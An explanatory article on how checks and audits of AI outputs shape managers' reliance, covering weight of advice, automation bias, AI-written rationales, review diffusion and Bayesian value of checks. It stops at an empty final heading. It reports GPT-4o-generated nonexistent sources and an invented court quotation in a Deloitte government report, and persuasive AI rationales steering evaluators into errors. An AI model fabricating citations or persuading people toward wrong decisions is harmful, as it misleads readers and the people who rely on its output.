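# How external validation and audit of AI outputs affect managers' reliance on them

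## What it means to rely on, validate and audit an AI output

Companies use artificial intelligence (AI) to forecast sales, rank job applicants and recommend prices, and their managers act on the results. External validation and audit are ways of checking those results or the systems that produce them. A check is external if whoever does it is independent of both the manager who will use the output and the people or system that produced it. The checker could be a colleague who looks over one figure or an accountancy firm that spends weeks on a supplier's records. Researchers have studied whether people who hear about such checks follow the AI more, and whether they make better decisions. The two outcomes should be kept separate, because a check can easily make managers follow the AI more without improving their decisions.

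### From the model to the order

For example, a purchasing manager at a drinks wholesaler has to order bottled water for next week. Before she opens the forecasting tool, she plans to order 60 pallets. The tool forecasts 80, and she orders 70.

The 80 reached her desk by a fairly standard route. *FVA A Reality Check*, an article on measuring whether each step in a forecasting process improves the forecast, describes a simple version in which sales history goes into a model, the model produces a statistical forecast, management reviews and perhaps overrides it, and the final number goes to downstream planning systems. Someone else could check the work at almost any point. An analyst could inspect the sales history, for instance to see whether a week of empty shelves was recorded as a week without demand. A specialist could test the model on past weeks that weren't used to build it. A colleague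 could review the 80 before the manager does.

Many forecasts are also revised before they reach the manager, because the sales history doesn't include next week's promotion. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents*, describe a system at the travel company Trip.com in which a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, makes these revisions. The language model can change only one column of the table, so the past sales and the original forecast stay fixed. The system logs each change with the evidence for it. A reviewer can therefore check why the forecast was raised for a holiday and later compare actual sales with both versions of the forecast.

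When the manager changes the number from 80 to 70, she is using her judgement, which does not count as a check because nobody independent has looked at the number yet. Her change may not make it more accurate either. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that planners' adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products.

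### Trust, reliance and the four outcomes

Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is a behaviour. In *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025) use a standard definition from organisational psychology, in which trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions because you expect that party to do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor it. Here, a manager relies on an AI output when she acts on it or moves her own judgement towards it.

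Trust and reliance usually go together, though not always. Schlicker and colleagues point out that a person who trusts a system may still do the task herself when a mistake would be expensive, and that behaviour which looks like trust may come from time pressure. Our manager might think well of the tool but ignore it because she nearly lost her job over last summer's overstock, or think it is rubbish but copy its number because the supplier's cut-off is in five minutes. So when managers report in a survey that they trust an audited system more, we still don't know what they would order.

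Whether reliance is a good thing depends on the output, which gives four cases.

| | Manager follows the output | Manager sets the output aside |
|---|---|---|
| Output is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| Output is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

The grid is simple enough to be useful, but it has known faults. The main one is that it ignores what the person thought before seeing the AI's answer. Suppose the manager had already settled on 80, the tool also came up with 80, and 80 was wrong. The grid would count this as overreliance, even though the AI changed nothing. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measure these outcomes. Ten used the grid more or less unchanged. Another ten used a stricter scheme, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. In this scheme, people give their own answer before they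 see the AI's, and the researchers count only the cases where the two disagree. This measures whether people can tell good advice from bad and act on the difference.

Forecasts raise a further difficulty, since they are almost never exactly right. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) offers a way round it by comparing the AI's advice with the answer that the person would have reached alone. Overreliance is then following advice that is worse than one's own answer, and underreliance is neglecting advice that is better. If 74 pallets sell next week, the tool's 80 was off by 6 and the manager's 60 was off by 14, so by this standard ignoring the tool would have been underreliance even though the tool was wrong. (She can't know this until the week is over, of course, which is why a check beforehand is worth having at all.)

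### Weight of advice

The manager neither followed the tool nor set it aside. She went halfway, and many studies use a measure that can register this, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

For her order, this is (70 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60) = 0.5. A value of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it fully.

The formula needs the first estimate because, as *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) explains, people can reach a final answer close to the model's from different starting points. If the manager had ended at 78, she might have started at 60, for a weight of 0.9, or at 77, for a weight of 0.33.

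*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) notes that the measure can fall below 0 or rise above 1, and that it becomes unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate. An order of 55 would give −0.25 because it moves away from the advice. If her first estimate were 79, a move of three pallets to 82 would give a weight of 3. When the first estimate and the advice are the same, the formula divides by zero. Zysk, Markus and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Direct and Third-Party Control*, had to exclude eight people from their analysis for this reason.

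Weight of advice can also be read as a belief about how precise the advice is. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* models a person who averages her own estimate and the advice, weighting each by how precise she thinks it is. If *r* is the precision she credits to the advice relative to her own estimate, her weight of advice is *r* ÷ (1 + *r*). A weight of 0.5 then means that she considers the tool exactly as precise as herself (*r* = 1), and a weight of 0.75 means that she considers it three times as precise. If a label reading "independently verified" moved managers from 0.5 to 0.75, it would, on this reading, have tripled the precision they credit to the tool relative to their own. Whether that increase was justified depends on how many wrong outputs the check behind the label would have caught.

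A high weight can make a manager's estimate better or worse. If 74 pallets sell, the manager's error is 14 at a weight of 0, 4 at a weight of 0.5 and 6 at a weight of 1, and the ideal weight would have been 0.7. If only 58 sell, the errors are 2, 12 and 22, so any weight on the tool's advice increases the error. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) makes the general point that weight of advice measures how much people rely on advice, and that measuring whether they should have relied on it is considerably harder. An experiment in which people give more weight to checked advice therefore shows that the check increased their reliance. To show that the check helped them, the experimenters also need to know how good the advice was, and preferably to have made some of it wrong.

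### An output, a model, an organisation

"It's been checked" can refer to at least three objects, and they sit at very different distances from the 80 on the desk.

Output verification checks one particular answer. A colleague might compare the 80 with the same week last year, look up the promotion calendar and redo the arithmetic. If the number passes, the manager learns that somebody examined it and found nothing wrong. She does not learn that it is right, because no one can confirm a forecast in advance. The check can confirm only that the inputs and reasoning hold up, and it has no bearing on next week's forecast.

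Validation tests whether a model performs well enough for a stated use, on data from that use. Banks have done this for longer than most. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US bank regulators, validators check whether the design and assumptions make sense, compare the model's outputs with what later happened, and keep monitoring the model as markets and products change. The guidance isn't binding, and it excludes generative and agentic AI as too new, so it wouldn't cover a forecasting agent like the one at Trip.com.

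Passing validation shows the manager that, over many weeks and on sales like hers, the model's errors stayed within a tolerable range. That track record is valuable, but she can't tell from it whether next week will be one of the bad ones. Liao and colleagues ran TimesFM, a general-purpose forecasting model, on daily ticket sales for a Chinese air route, and it kept forecasting sales at the pre-holiday level through the Spring Festival, when they slumped. Its forecasts for the holiday missed by 263% on average. This is one route and one holiday, chosen to showcase the researchers' revision system, but a model with a respectable average error over the year could easily have a week like it. The Federal Reserve warns that substantial risk can remain after rigorous validation, and that even a sound model becomes risky when people misapply it. For example, validation on weekly orders for regional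 warehouses doesn't show that a model can forecast sales of a new flavour in a single shop.

An audit examines a system, its records or its governance against stated criteria and ends in a report. In *Auditing large language models*, Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023) stress that the process is systematic and independent. They distinguish between audits of the company that provides a model, audits of the model before release, and audits of the applications built on it. An audit may therefore cover the application a manager uses, or only the model or company behind it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors of the most advanced AI developers to examine the whole organisation, including its security and how it makes decisions, because testing models in isolation misses risks that arise elsewhere.

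Auditors also state how sure they are, and this stated confidence is called assurance. The IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the international standard for assurance work outside historical financial statements, defines two levels. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then gives an opinion. For limited assurance, the auditor accepts a higher risk and reports only whether anything came up that suggests a material misstatement. In practice, this usually means different or fewer tests, or smaller samples, according to *Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance*, a guide from ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales. Both kinds of assurance apply to a specific claim. If the claim is "average forecast error last year was 9%", reasonable assurance gives the manager good grounds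 to believe the 9%, but it doesn't provide reasonable assurance about the 80.

A certificate is a label or seal showing that a system has passed an audit, and in AI that is often a management system. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI. In *ISO 42001 Explained*, the certifier DQS describes an independent audit in two stages, followed by a certificate and periodic surveillance to keep it valid. ISO (2025) has since published rules for the bodies that do this work, and says that schemes for certifying AI products come under a separate standard. A manager who sees "ISO 42001 certified" on her supplier's website can infer that an outside body found the supplier's way of managing AI to conform to the standard. She can infer very little about whether a forecast of how many pallets of water she needs is accurate, because a well-run supplier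 may still sell a mediocre forecasting model, and even a good model may perform badly in some weeks.

Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for drawing a conclusion about the whole from a check of one part. The manager risks the reverse mistake of trusting one number because the whole company has a seal. Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as developers change the model or the software around it, and they want findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

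### Who does the checking

A colleague is the validator most likely to look at the actual output, and may know things that aren't in any model's data, such as that a big customer is about to close. But a colleague who helped build the forecast isn't external to it, and one who reports to the manager may be reluctant to contradict her.

An internal validation unit examines models. In its guidance, the Federal Reserve asks for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with the expertise to find faults, the independence to stay objective and enough standing in the organisation to get changes made. Without that standing, a unit can find a fault and still fail to stop the model's use. Models bought from outside are harder to examine because the vendor may not disclose the code, data or method.

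Under the same guidance, internal auditors assess whether the company's practices for managing models are rigorous and whether people follow them. They would not normally repeat the validation. If the manager hears that internal audit has "been through" the forecasting system, this most likely means that somebody confirmed that validation takes place and is done properly, without rerunning any forecasts.

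Outside auditors include certification bodies and, increasingly, accountancy firms. BSI, which itself sells AI certification, wrote in 2025 that the Big Four were understood to be starting their own AI audit programmes. An outside auditor has no stake in the manager's order or the developers' careers, but does have a stake in the supplier if the supplier is paying.

The newest way to validate an AI output is to have another AI check it. The second AI can check every forecast every day, which no colleague will do, and the Federal Reserve lists comparing one model with another among the tools of validation. But the Federal Reserve also asks banks to consider risk across all their models, because models that share data, assumptions or methods can fail at the same time. It had ordinary bank models in mind, but the same reasoning applies when one AI checks another. If the forecasting tool and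 the AI that checks it were both trained on a sales history that counts empty shelves as no demand, the second AI will probably approve the tool's mistaken forecasts, and the manager will see two systems in agreement.

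## How managers come to act on outputs that nobody has checked

Each of these checks takes someone's time, and a manager can act without any of them. If the purchasing manager orders 80 pallets of water, 80 pallets will arrive whether or not anyone has checked the forecast.

### How often people check

Surveys differ widely on how much AI output people check, partly because they ask different questions. In July 2024 the consultancy McKinsey, which advises companies on adopting AI, surveyed 1,491 people in 101 countries for *The state of AI* (2025). Among those whose organisations used generative AI, 27% said employees reviewed all of its output before using it. A similar share said employees checked a fifth or less. People in legal, business and other professional services were much more likely than others to say everything was reviewed.

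*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, carried out for the University of Melbourne and KPMG, an accountancy firm that sells advice on AI. Of the employees who used AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating it.

These findings are compatible. A financial controller might trace every AI-generated figure that goes into the accounts and still send an AI-written email without rereading it. She could truthfully say both that her team checks everything that matters and that she has relied on AI without checking. Her colleagues in marketing might rarely check anything, because nobody will later compare a slogan with a set of records. Readers can therefore infer little from a company-wide percentage about whether anyone checked a particular forecast. Both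 surveys are about two years old, and habits may have changed since.

A document that a manager has reviewed may still contain most of its errors. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in finance and human resources, most of whom said they reviewed AI-generated content more thoroughly. About a week later, many of the managers reviewed documents in which the researchers had planted errors. Those who were told that an AI tool had written the drafts found about 41% of the errors on average, though they had only 20 minutes for up to five documents and may not have reached some of the errors.

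### Automation bias

Some people don't check because a machine has already given them an answer. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion instead of looking for evidence themselves. It can lead to errors of omission, where someone misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it, and errors of commission, where someone follows a machine's wrong advice.

The idea came out of research on cockpits. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task, some with an automated aid and some without. When the aid failed to flag an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. Both groups could see the gauges, so the aid had made students worse at noticing events they could have seen for themselves.

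Shaw and Nave (2026) ran a similar test with a chatbot in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They gave 359 people in a university laboratory seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. About a third of the participants worked alone, and the others could consult ChatGPT. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others. It gave a short explanation with every answer.

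Participants consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did and it was right, they followed it 92.7% of the time. When it was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. (People presumably asked for help when they were unsure, so the second figure may overstate how readily they would have dropped an answer they already had.) The comparison of accuracy doesn't have this problem, because chance decided who had access to the chatbot and which of its answers were wrong:

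| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available, its answer right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available, its answer wrong | 31.5% |

About half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, so the people who had it were roughly 5 percentage points more accurate overall than those who worked alone. Their confidence was 11.7 points higher, and it wasn't significantly lower among those who happened to get more of the wrong answers.

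Shaw and Nave think that this goes beyond automation bias. They call it "cognitive surrender", meaning that people stop reasoning about the problem altogether and may come to regard the AI's reasoning as their own. The experiment doesn't really show what participants were thinking, and for a manager's purposes the behaviour is the same under either name. Participants who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow the wrong answers, and those who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow them. The participants were not managers, though, and no budget depended on their answers to the puzzles.

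The puzzles are useful because their answers take only seconds to check. If the ball costs 10 cents, the bat costs $1.10 and the two together cost $1.20, which is wrong. Yet most of the people who received a wrong answer from the chatbot still adopted it. Making checks easier is therefore unlikely to solve the whole problem.

### The cost of checking

Most managers need much more than a few seconds to check an output. The verification cost of an output is the time, skill and money a manager needs to find out whether it is right. By the time the purchasing manager has checked the 80 against last year's sales and the promotion calendar, she has more or less made the forecast herself, which she was using the tool to avoid.

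Managers can lack the expertise to check an output as well as the time. Lev Tankelevitch, a Microsoft researcher quoted by Fast Company Middle East, points out that people who suspect an AI output is wrong may not know enough to correct it. This matters most in technical work such as code, data analysis and financial reports. A marketing director may be able to tell whether an AI analysis of customer churn reaches a surprising conclusion, but not whether its statistical method suits the data. Another hour wouldn't help her much, though an analyst might settle the question in ten minutes.

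Deadlines make both problems worse. In the second of their three experiments, Shaw and Nave put participants under time pressure. A correct chatbot made up for some of the accuracy that people lost by hurrying, but a faulty one still lowered their accuracy. This helps explain why busy managers come to depend on AI, since it is most useful to them in the weeks when they have the least time to check it.

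One remedy is to have the AI explain its output, so that the manager can inspect its reasoning without redoing the work. Whether this works seems to depend on how hard the explanation is to check. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an earlier experiment in which an AI summarised a passage and explained its summary. Working through the explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage, and people tended to accept the summary without doing either.

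Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, reasoned that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's output against what they stand to gain from it. They tested this in five studies with 731 participants, in which an AI suggested the exit to a maze. In some conditions the AI also highlighted the route, so participants could check whether it ran through a wall, which is easier than solving a large maze. With hard mazes, participants who saw the highlighted route were less likely to accept a wrong exit than those who saw only the suggestion. Participants also relied less on wrong suggestions when a correct answer paid more.

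A few business outputs resemble the maze. If the forecasting tool's output gives a promotion starting on Tuesday as the reason for raising the forecast to 80, the manager can check the promotions calendar. Many explanations, such as "Demand is likely to strengthen given favourable seasonal conditions", sound like reasons but cannot be checked against any document.

### Explanations that persuade

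Large language models can write a fluent paragraph in support of almost any recommendation. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage*, tested how such paragraphs affect people who screen proposals. They worked with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social enterprises, and used 48 real entries to its 2024 challenge on global health equity. The 228 evaluators (72 experts and 156 community screeners) had to decide whether each entry was good enough for the next round. Each evaluator worked under two of three conditions: unaided, with a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, or with that recommendation and a written rationale.

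Evaluators who saw AI recommendations, with or without a rationale, were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry than those working alone. When the AI recommended failing an entry on objective grounds, meaning measurable facts, adding a rationale made no significant difference to how often evaluators followed it. When the grounds were subjective, meaning matters of opinion, evaluators followed the AI 12 percentage points more often if it gave a rationale. Experts responded much as non-experts did.

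This pattern fits the explanation based on how much effort checking takes. An evaluator can check a factual claim against the application, so a written rationale adds little. Rationales changed more decisions about originality, where she has nothing to check the judgement against. Lane and colleagues also warn that these rationales do not record how the model reached its recommendation. The model generates both the recommendation and the rationale from patterns in its training data, so a convincing rationale shows that the recommendation can be defended but is little evidence that it is right.

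The same team analysed 3,002 screening decisions in a later paper on the experiment, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025). Evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to side with its recommendations, and screening was better in both AI conditions than without AI. Adding rationales to the recommendations made evaluators follow them more often but didn't improve their decisions. There were also signs that the rationales led evaluators to reject more of the unconventional entries with high potential.

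Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a newer version of the paper in which bare recommendations improved decisions but recommendations with rationales did not. In the earlier version, people given rationales still did better than people with no AI. Rationales added nothing to the bare recommendation in either version. According to Wright, the extra mistakes people made with rationales were mostly rejections of good ideas, and they happened because the rationales discouraged evaluators from overruling the AI when it was wrong. The AI counted as wrong when an independent panel of experts disagreed with it, which is a sensible benchmark, although a panel can also misjudge an early-stage idea.

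Evaluators who clicked around more when the AI recommended failing an entry on objective grounds were more likely to overrule it, particularly if they had a rationale to read. Reading closely may have exposed weak arguments, or evaluators who already disagreed with the AI may have clicked more because they were looking for reasons to reject its recommendation.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people online to answer questions with known answers, judging either whether a student had passed a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a table of facts about the individual and a prediction from the language model GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. One group saw no explanation for the prediction. The others saw one written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely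 persuasive style.

With explanations, people followed the model more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Their accuracy didn't change significantly, and more persuasive prose made no clear difference to it. The researchers had expected more persuasive explanations to lower accuracy, so the result was mildly reassuring for them. It is less reassuring for a company that has added explanations as a safeguard, because the explanations didn't make the predictions easier to check. The facts were already in the table, and a well-written paragraph about a student's study habits can't show whether he passed.

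Explanations can also lead managers to neglect what they know and the model doesn't. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) found that showing people an AI's reasoning led them to trust it too much and use less of their own knowledge. A purchasing manager who knows that a big customer is about to close has good reason to overrule the model's figure of 80, but a persuasive paragraph about seasonal demand may lead her to disregard what she knows.

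### The assumption that someone else has checked

A manager may also skip a check because she thinks it is somebody else's job. By the time a forecast reaches her, it has passed through a data team, a software supplier and perhaps a planner, and she may naturally assume that one of them checked it. The planner may be counting on her to do so. A label saying the system passed an audit could encourage the same assumption. Wiles and colleagues cite earlier research by Callen Anthony on professionals who did not understand an analytical tool's calculations and relied on validation routines to make it seem legitimate.

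Their own experiment comes closest to testing the point on managers. It examined whether people review a document differently when they think of the AI that wrote it as a member of staff. Some companies now encourage this view of AI. Of the managers surveyed, 23% said their organisation listed AI agents on its organisational or workflow charts.

Of the 1,261 managers who took the first survey, 857 came back for the experiment and the researchers analysed 813. The finance managers reviewed budget documents and the human resources managers reviewed job descriptions. All of them received drafts with the same planted errors, but the researchers described the author in one of three ways:

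- an AI tool that the manager had recently started using
- an "AI employee" called ALEX-3, which had joined the team six months ago as the manager's direct report and appeared on the department's chart
- a human employee called Alex, also a direct report of six months' standing.

Across the whole sample, the description made no significant difference to any of the main outcomes. The effects appeared only among managers whose own companies already had AI agents on their charts:

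| Managers with AI agents on their company's chart | Told "AI tool" | Change when told "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Review score (F1, from 0 to 1) | 0.44 | down 0.07 |
| Share of planted errors found | 37% | down 7 points |
| Asked for another reviewer when this could cost them money | 50% | up 22 points |
| Responsibility assigned to themselves | 51% | down 9 points |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI system | 19% | up 8 points |

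The first row shows a 16% fall in the F1 score, which Wiles and colleagues call "error catching". This score combines the share of the errors that a manager found with the share of her flags that were real errors. The share of errors found fell by about 19% (7 points from 37%). The managers didn't react this way to the human Alex, so having a subordinate to blame doesn't fully explain the fall.

Managers who had read the "AI employee" description checked less well and asked for another reviewer more often than managers who had read about a tool. The researchers paid managers for asking if they had missed more than half of the errors and penalised them for asking if they hadn't, and the requests of the "AI employee" group matched their actual performance better. The requests were probably partly buck-passing, but these managers also seem to have known that their review was poor. Relying on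 another reviewer would do no harm in a company that really has one, but in many companies the request would go to another busy person who has the same reasons not to look closely.

When asking for another reviewer was free, 98% of the managers in the comparison group wanted one. People seem to rarely turn down a free check, which is one way an organisation can end up with several approvals for an output that nobody has read carefully.

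The result should be treated with caution, partly because it rests on a subgroup. If 23% of the 813 managers had AI agents on their charts, the subgroup was about 190 people, or a little over 60 for each description. The researchers also couldn't randomly assign managers to companies that put AI on their charts, and those companies tend to be larger and keener on AI. They did find that neither size, sector nor the managers' own use of AI produced the same pattern. The public part of the trial's registration, which Bedard (2026) filed as *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, lists error detection and requests for review among the outcomes but doesn't mention splitting managers by their company's chart, and the full analysis plan isn't public. The paper is a preliminary draft, and several of its authors work for the research institute of BCG, a consultancy. The finding seems plausible, but another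 team should replicate it before any company changes its chart because of it.

### Errors that come to light late or never

People usually learn to check by discovering their mistakes, and managers discover too few of theirs. If the purchasing manager orders 80 pallets and sells 74, she can see the six left over. But if she orders 60 and sells out by Thursday, she never learns how many she could have sold. Screening decisions hide mistakes even more, because a good proposal that an evaluator rejects goes no further. The AI's rationales encouraged this kind of mistake in the MIT Solve experiment, and nobody in an ordinary company would ever notice it.

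Faster feedback helps, but only partly. In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave told participants after each puzzle whether they had got it right, and paid them for correct answers. Performance improved, but wrong answers from the chatbot still lowered accuracy. Marusich and colleagues also gave feedback after every judgement, and people still followed the model more when its output came with an explanation. Both sets of experiments were short, however, and a manager who has used the same tool for two years may have learned where it tends to err.

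A manager who checks an AI tool's output every week will learn about its mistakes more slowly if the tool is good. If it makes a serious mistake in one week out of ten, she will find about five a year. If it makes one in a hundred weeks, she will find one about every two years, and she may well have stopped looking by then. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* reports research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that as AI becomes more reliable, companies will find it harder and more expensive to motivate people to oversee it. The remaining failures are rare and unpredictable, but they can still be costly.

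### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

Several of these causes acted together in a well-documented case from 2025. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the rules and computer system it uses to penalise jobseekers who miss their obligations. The department published the report in July. It was called an assurance review, so it was meant to be an external check, but it turned out to need checking itself.

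Christopher Rudge, a health and welfare law academic at the University of Sydney, read the published version and found that some of its sources did not exist. One was a book attributed to his colleague, on a subject outside her field. The report also included an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. Rudge told the press, and the *Australian Financial Review* ran the story in August.

At least three groups could have found the errors earlier by looking up the sources: whoever drafted the passages, the Deloitte staff who reviewed the report before it went to the client, and the officials who accepted it and put it online. Looking them up required no knowledge of AI, since a library catalogue will show in a minute or two that a book doesn't exist. But the report had about 140 references, and a reader without Rudge's background had no reason to suspect one more than another.

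We can only infer what each of them assumed. The department had hired a large professional firm partly to avoid doing this work itself, and its officials probably assumed that the firm had checked its own footnotes. Deloitte's reviewers may have assumed that the drafters had read what they cited. Footnotes encourage these assumptions because, in a report written by people, a footnote is a fairly good sign that somebody looked something up, and most readers treat it as one. A language model can produce a perfectly formatted reference without looking anything up, which makes footnotes a much less reliable sign even though they look the same.

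In October 2025 the department replaced the report with a corrected version that removed the invented quotation and the references to non-existent works. The new version also disclosed, unlike the first, that the team had used a generative AI model, GPT-4o, for part of the work. The Associated Press reported that Deloitte had confirmed that some footnotes and references were incorrect and agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee.

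The department said that the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed. Rudge was not convinced. He noticed that the corrected version often replaced one non-existent source with several real ones, and he took this to mean that the original claims had not come from any particular source. If he is right, the claims were written first and the evidence for them was found only after the errors were caught, so anyone who had tried to look up those references in July would have found a more serious problem than a bad footnote.

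## How much a passed check should raise a manager's confidence

The Australian officials had some reason to trust a report that a large firm had reviewed, since checked work is usually more reliable than unchecked work. How much more reliable it is depends on the check. We can calculate the difference with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

Suppose the drinks wholesaler also sells to restaurant chains on credit, and an AI tool recommends which chains should get it. If a chain pays, the company gains $100,000. If it defaults, the company loses $900,000. A recommendation is right if the chain would pay, and 85% of them are right. Before the credit manager acts, an outside analyst checks each recommendation. She catches 70% of the wrong ones and wrongly flags 5% of the right ones. (All of these figures are invented.)

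### What a pass means

The calculation needs three numbers: the share of outputs that are right (85%), the detection rate (70%) and the false-alarm rate (5%). Over 10,000 recommendations, they give these results:

| | Analyst passes it | Analyst flags it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation is right | 8,075 | 425 | 8,500 |
| Recommendation is wrong | 450 | 1,050 | 1,500 |
| Total | 8,525 | 1,475 | 10,000 |

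Of the 8,525 recommendations that pass, 8,075 are right, which is 94.7%. If *p* is the share of outputs that are right, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the general formula is:

probability of being right after a pass = *p*(1 − *f*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)]

So a pass should raise the manager's confidence from 85% to about 95%, and roughly one in 19 passed recommendations is still wrong. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a guide to probability for physicians, describes mistaking a test result for the truth as the most important error people make with tests.

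The guide also gives a version of the rule that is easier to do mentally. Before the check, the odds that a recommendation is right are 85 to 15, or about 5.7 to 1. Right recommendations pass 95% of the time and wrong ones 30% of the time, so a pass multiplies the odds by 0.95 ÷ 0.30, or about 3.2. The odds after a pass are about 18 to 1, which is again a probability of 94.7%.

The value of a pass depends mostly on the share of errors the checker catches, so the manager should ask for that figure, which people who announce that something has been "independently verified" rarely mention. If the analyst caught 90% of errors instead of 70%, the multiplier would rise to 9.5, and a pass would raise the manager's confidence to 98.2%. If she still caught 70% but never raised a false alarm, the multiplier would rise only to 3.3.

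### When to act

Whether 94.7% is high enough depends on the stakes. Acting pays on average if the probability of being right, times the gain, exceeds the probability of being wrong, times the loss. Rearranged, the rule is to act if:

probability of being right > loss ÷ (gain + loss)

The credit manager's threshold is 900,000 ÷ 1,000,000, or 90%. Without the check, he should refuse every chain, because acting on recommendations that are right 85% of the time would lose an average of $50,000 each time. After a pass, he should give credit. If a mistake cost only as much as a success earned, the threshold would be 50%, and he could act at 85% without the check.

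Doctors use the same rule to decide when to treat a patient who may or may not have a disease. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold in an equivalent form, 1 ÷ (1 + benefit ÷ harm), and also lets the decision-maker weigh harms more heavily than benefits. If the credit manager weighed a dollar of loss twice as heavily as a dollar of gain, his threshold would be 94.7%, and a pass would leave him almost exactly undecided.

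The value of the check is the difference it makes to the average result. With the analyst's check, the manager gains $100,000 on each of the 80.75% of recommendations where he gives credit to a good customer, and loses $900,000 on each of the 4.5% where he gives credit to a customer who defaults. That averages $80,750 − $40,500 = $40,250 per recommendation, compared with $0 if he refuses everyone. The company should therefore pay the analyst up to about $40,000 per recommendation. A perfect check would be worth $85,000. The analyst's check is worth less because she misses some defaults, which lowers the average by $40,500, and turns away some good customers, which lowers it by $4,250.

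### Checks that can't change the decision

A check has no value if the manager would do the same whatever the result. If only 70% of the tool's recommendations were right, a pass would raise the probability to 88%, still below the 90% needed to give credit, so the manager would refuse everyone with or without the analyst. If 99.5% were right, even a flagged recommendation would have a 93% chance of being right, so he should give credit anyway. With these stakes, the analyst's check is worth something only if between about 74% and 99.2% of recommendations are right. If she charged $10,000 per recommendation, the range would narrow to between about 77% and 98%.

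Pauker and Kassirer worked out the two limits for medical tests in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). A doctor should withhold treatment without testing if the probability of disease is below the lower limit, and treat without testing if it is above the upper one. In an example from *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a patient whose chest pain follows the typical pattern has a 90% chance of coronary artery disease. An abnormal exercise test raises this to 98% and a normal one lowers it to 76%, but most physicians would begin treatment at well below 76%, so the test wouldn't change their decision to treat.

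AI systems, too, buy checks they would do better to skip. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) describes 74 scenarios in which language models could pay to test a collaborator before working with it. Skipping the test was the best choice in 32 of them, but Gemini bought one in 26 of those 32 and Sonnet in 29. In 17 scenarios, neither available test would have reduced later costs. A company that sends every AI output through the same review is probably paying for some checks that don't reduce its later costs.

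### When the check covers the whole system

Unlike the analyst's review, an audit of the AI system doesn't distinguish one recommendation from another, so it can only change what the manager believes about the 85% figure. The manager can still apply Bayes' rule, but to update beliefs about the system rather than about a single output.

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 330 people built around this calculation. Participants judged loan applications, hotel reviews and images of skin, and could hand any decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. The researchers expected people working alone to be right about 55% of the time. In some conditions, participants saw an accuracy label for each system, which was high for all the good systems but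 also for a third of the bad ones.

Whether an honest label showing a high score justifies delegating a task depends on how many of the available systems are good. With four good systems and six bad ones, a system picked at random would be right 45% of the time, so people should do the task themselves. Six of the ten systems have the high score, and four of those are good, so a system picked from the six would be right 65% of the time. The label therefore makes delegating the better choice. With one good system and nine bad ones, four systems have the high score but only one of them is good. A system picked from those four would be right about 34% of the time, so people should still do the task themselves.

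Participants used the labels to avoid bad systems, which is consistent with the calculation. But they didn't delegate more often when they had labels, even when four in ten systems were good and the label should have changed their decision.

### Whether the manager should keep checking

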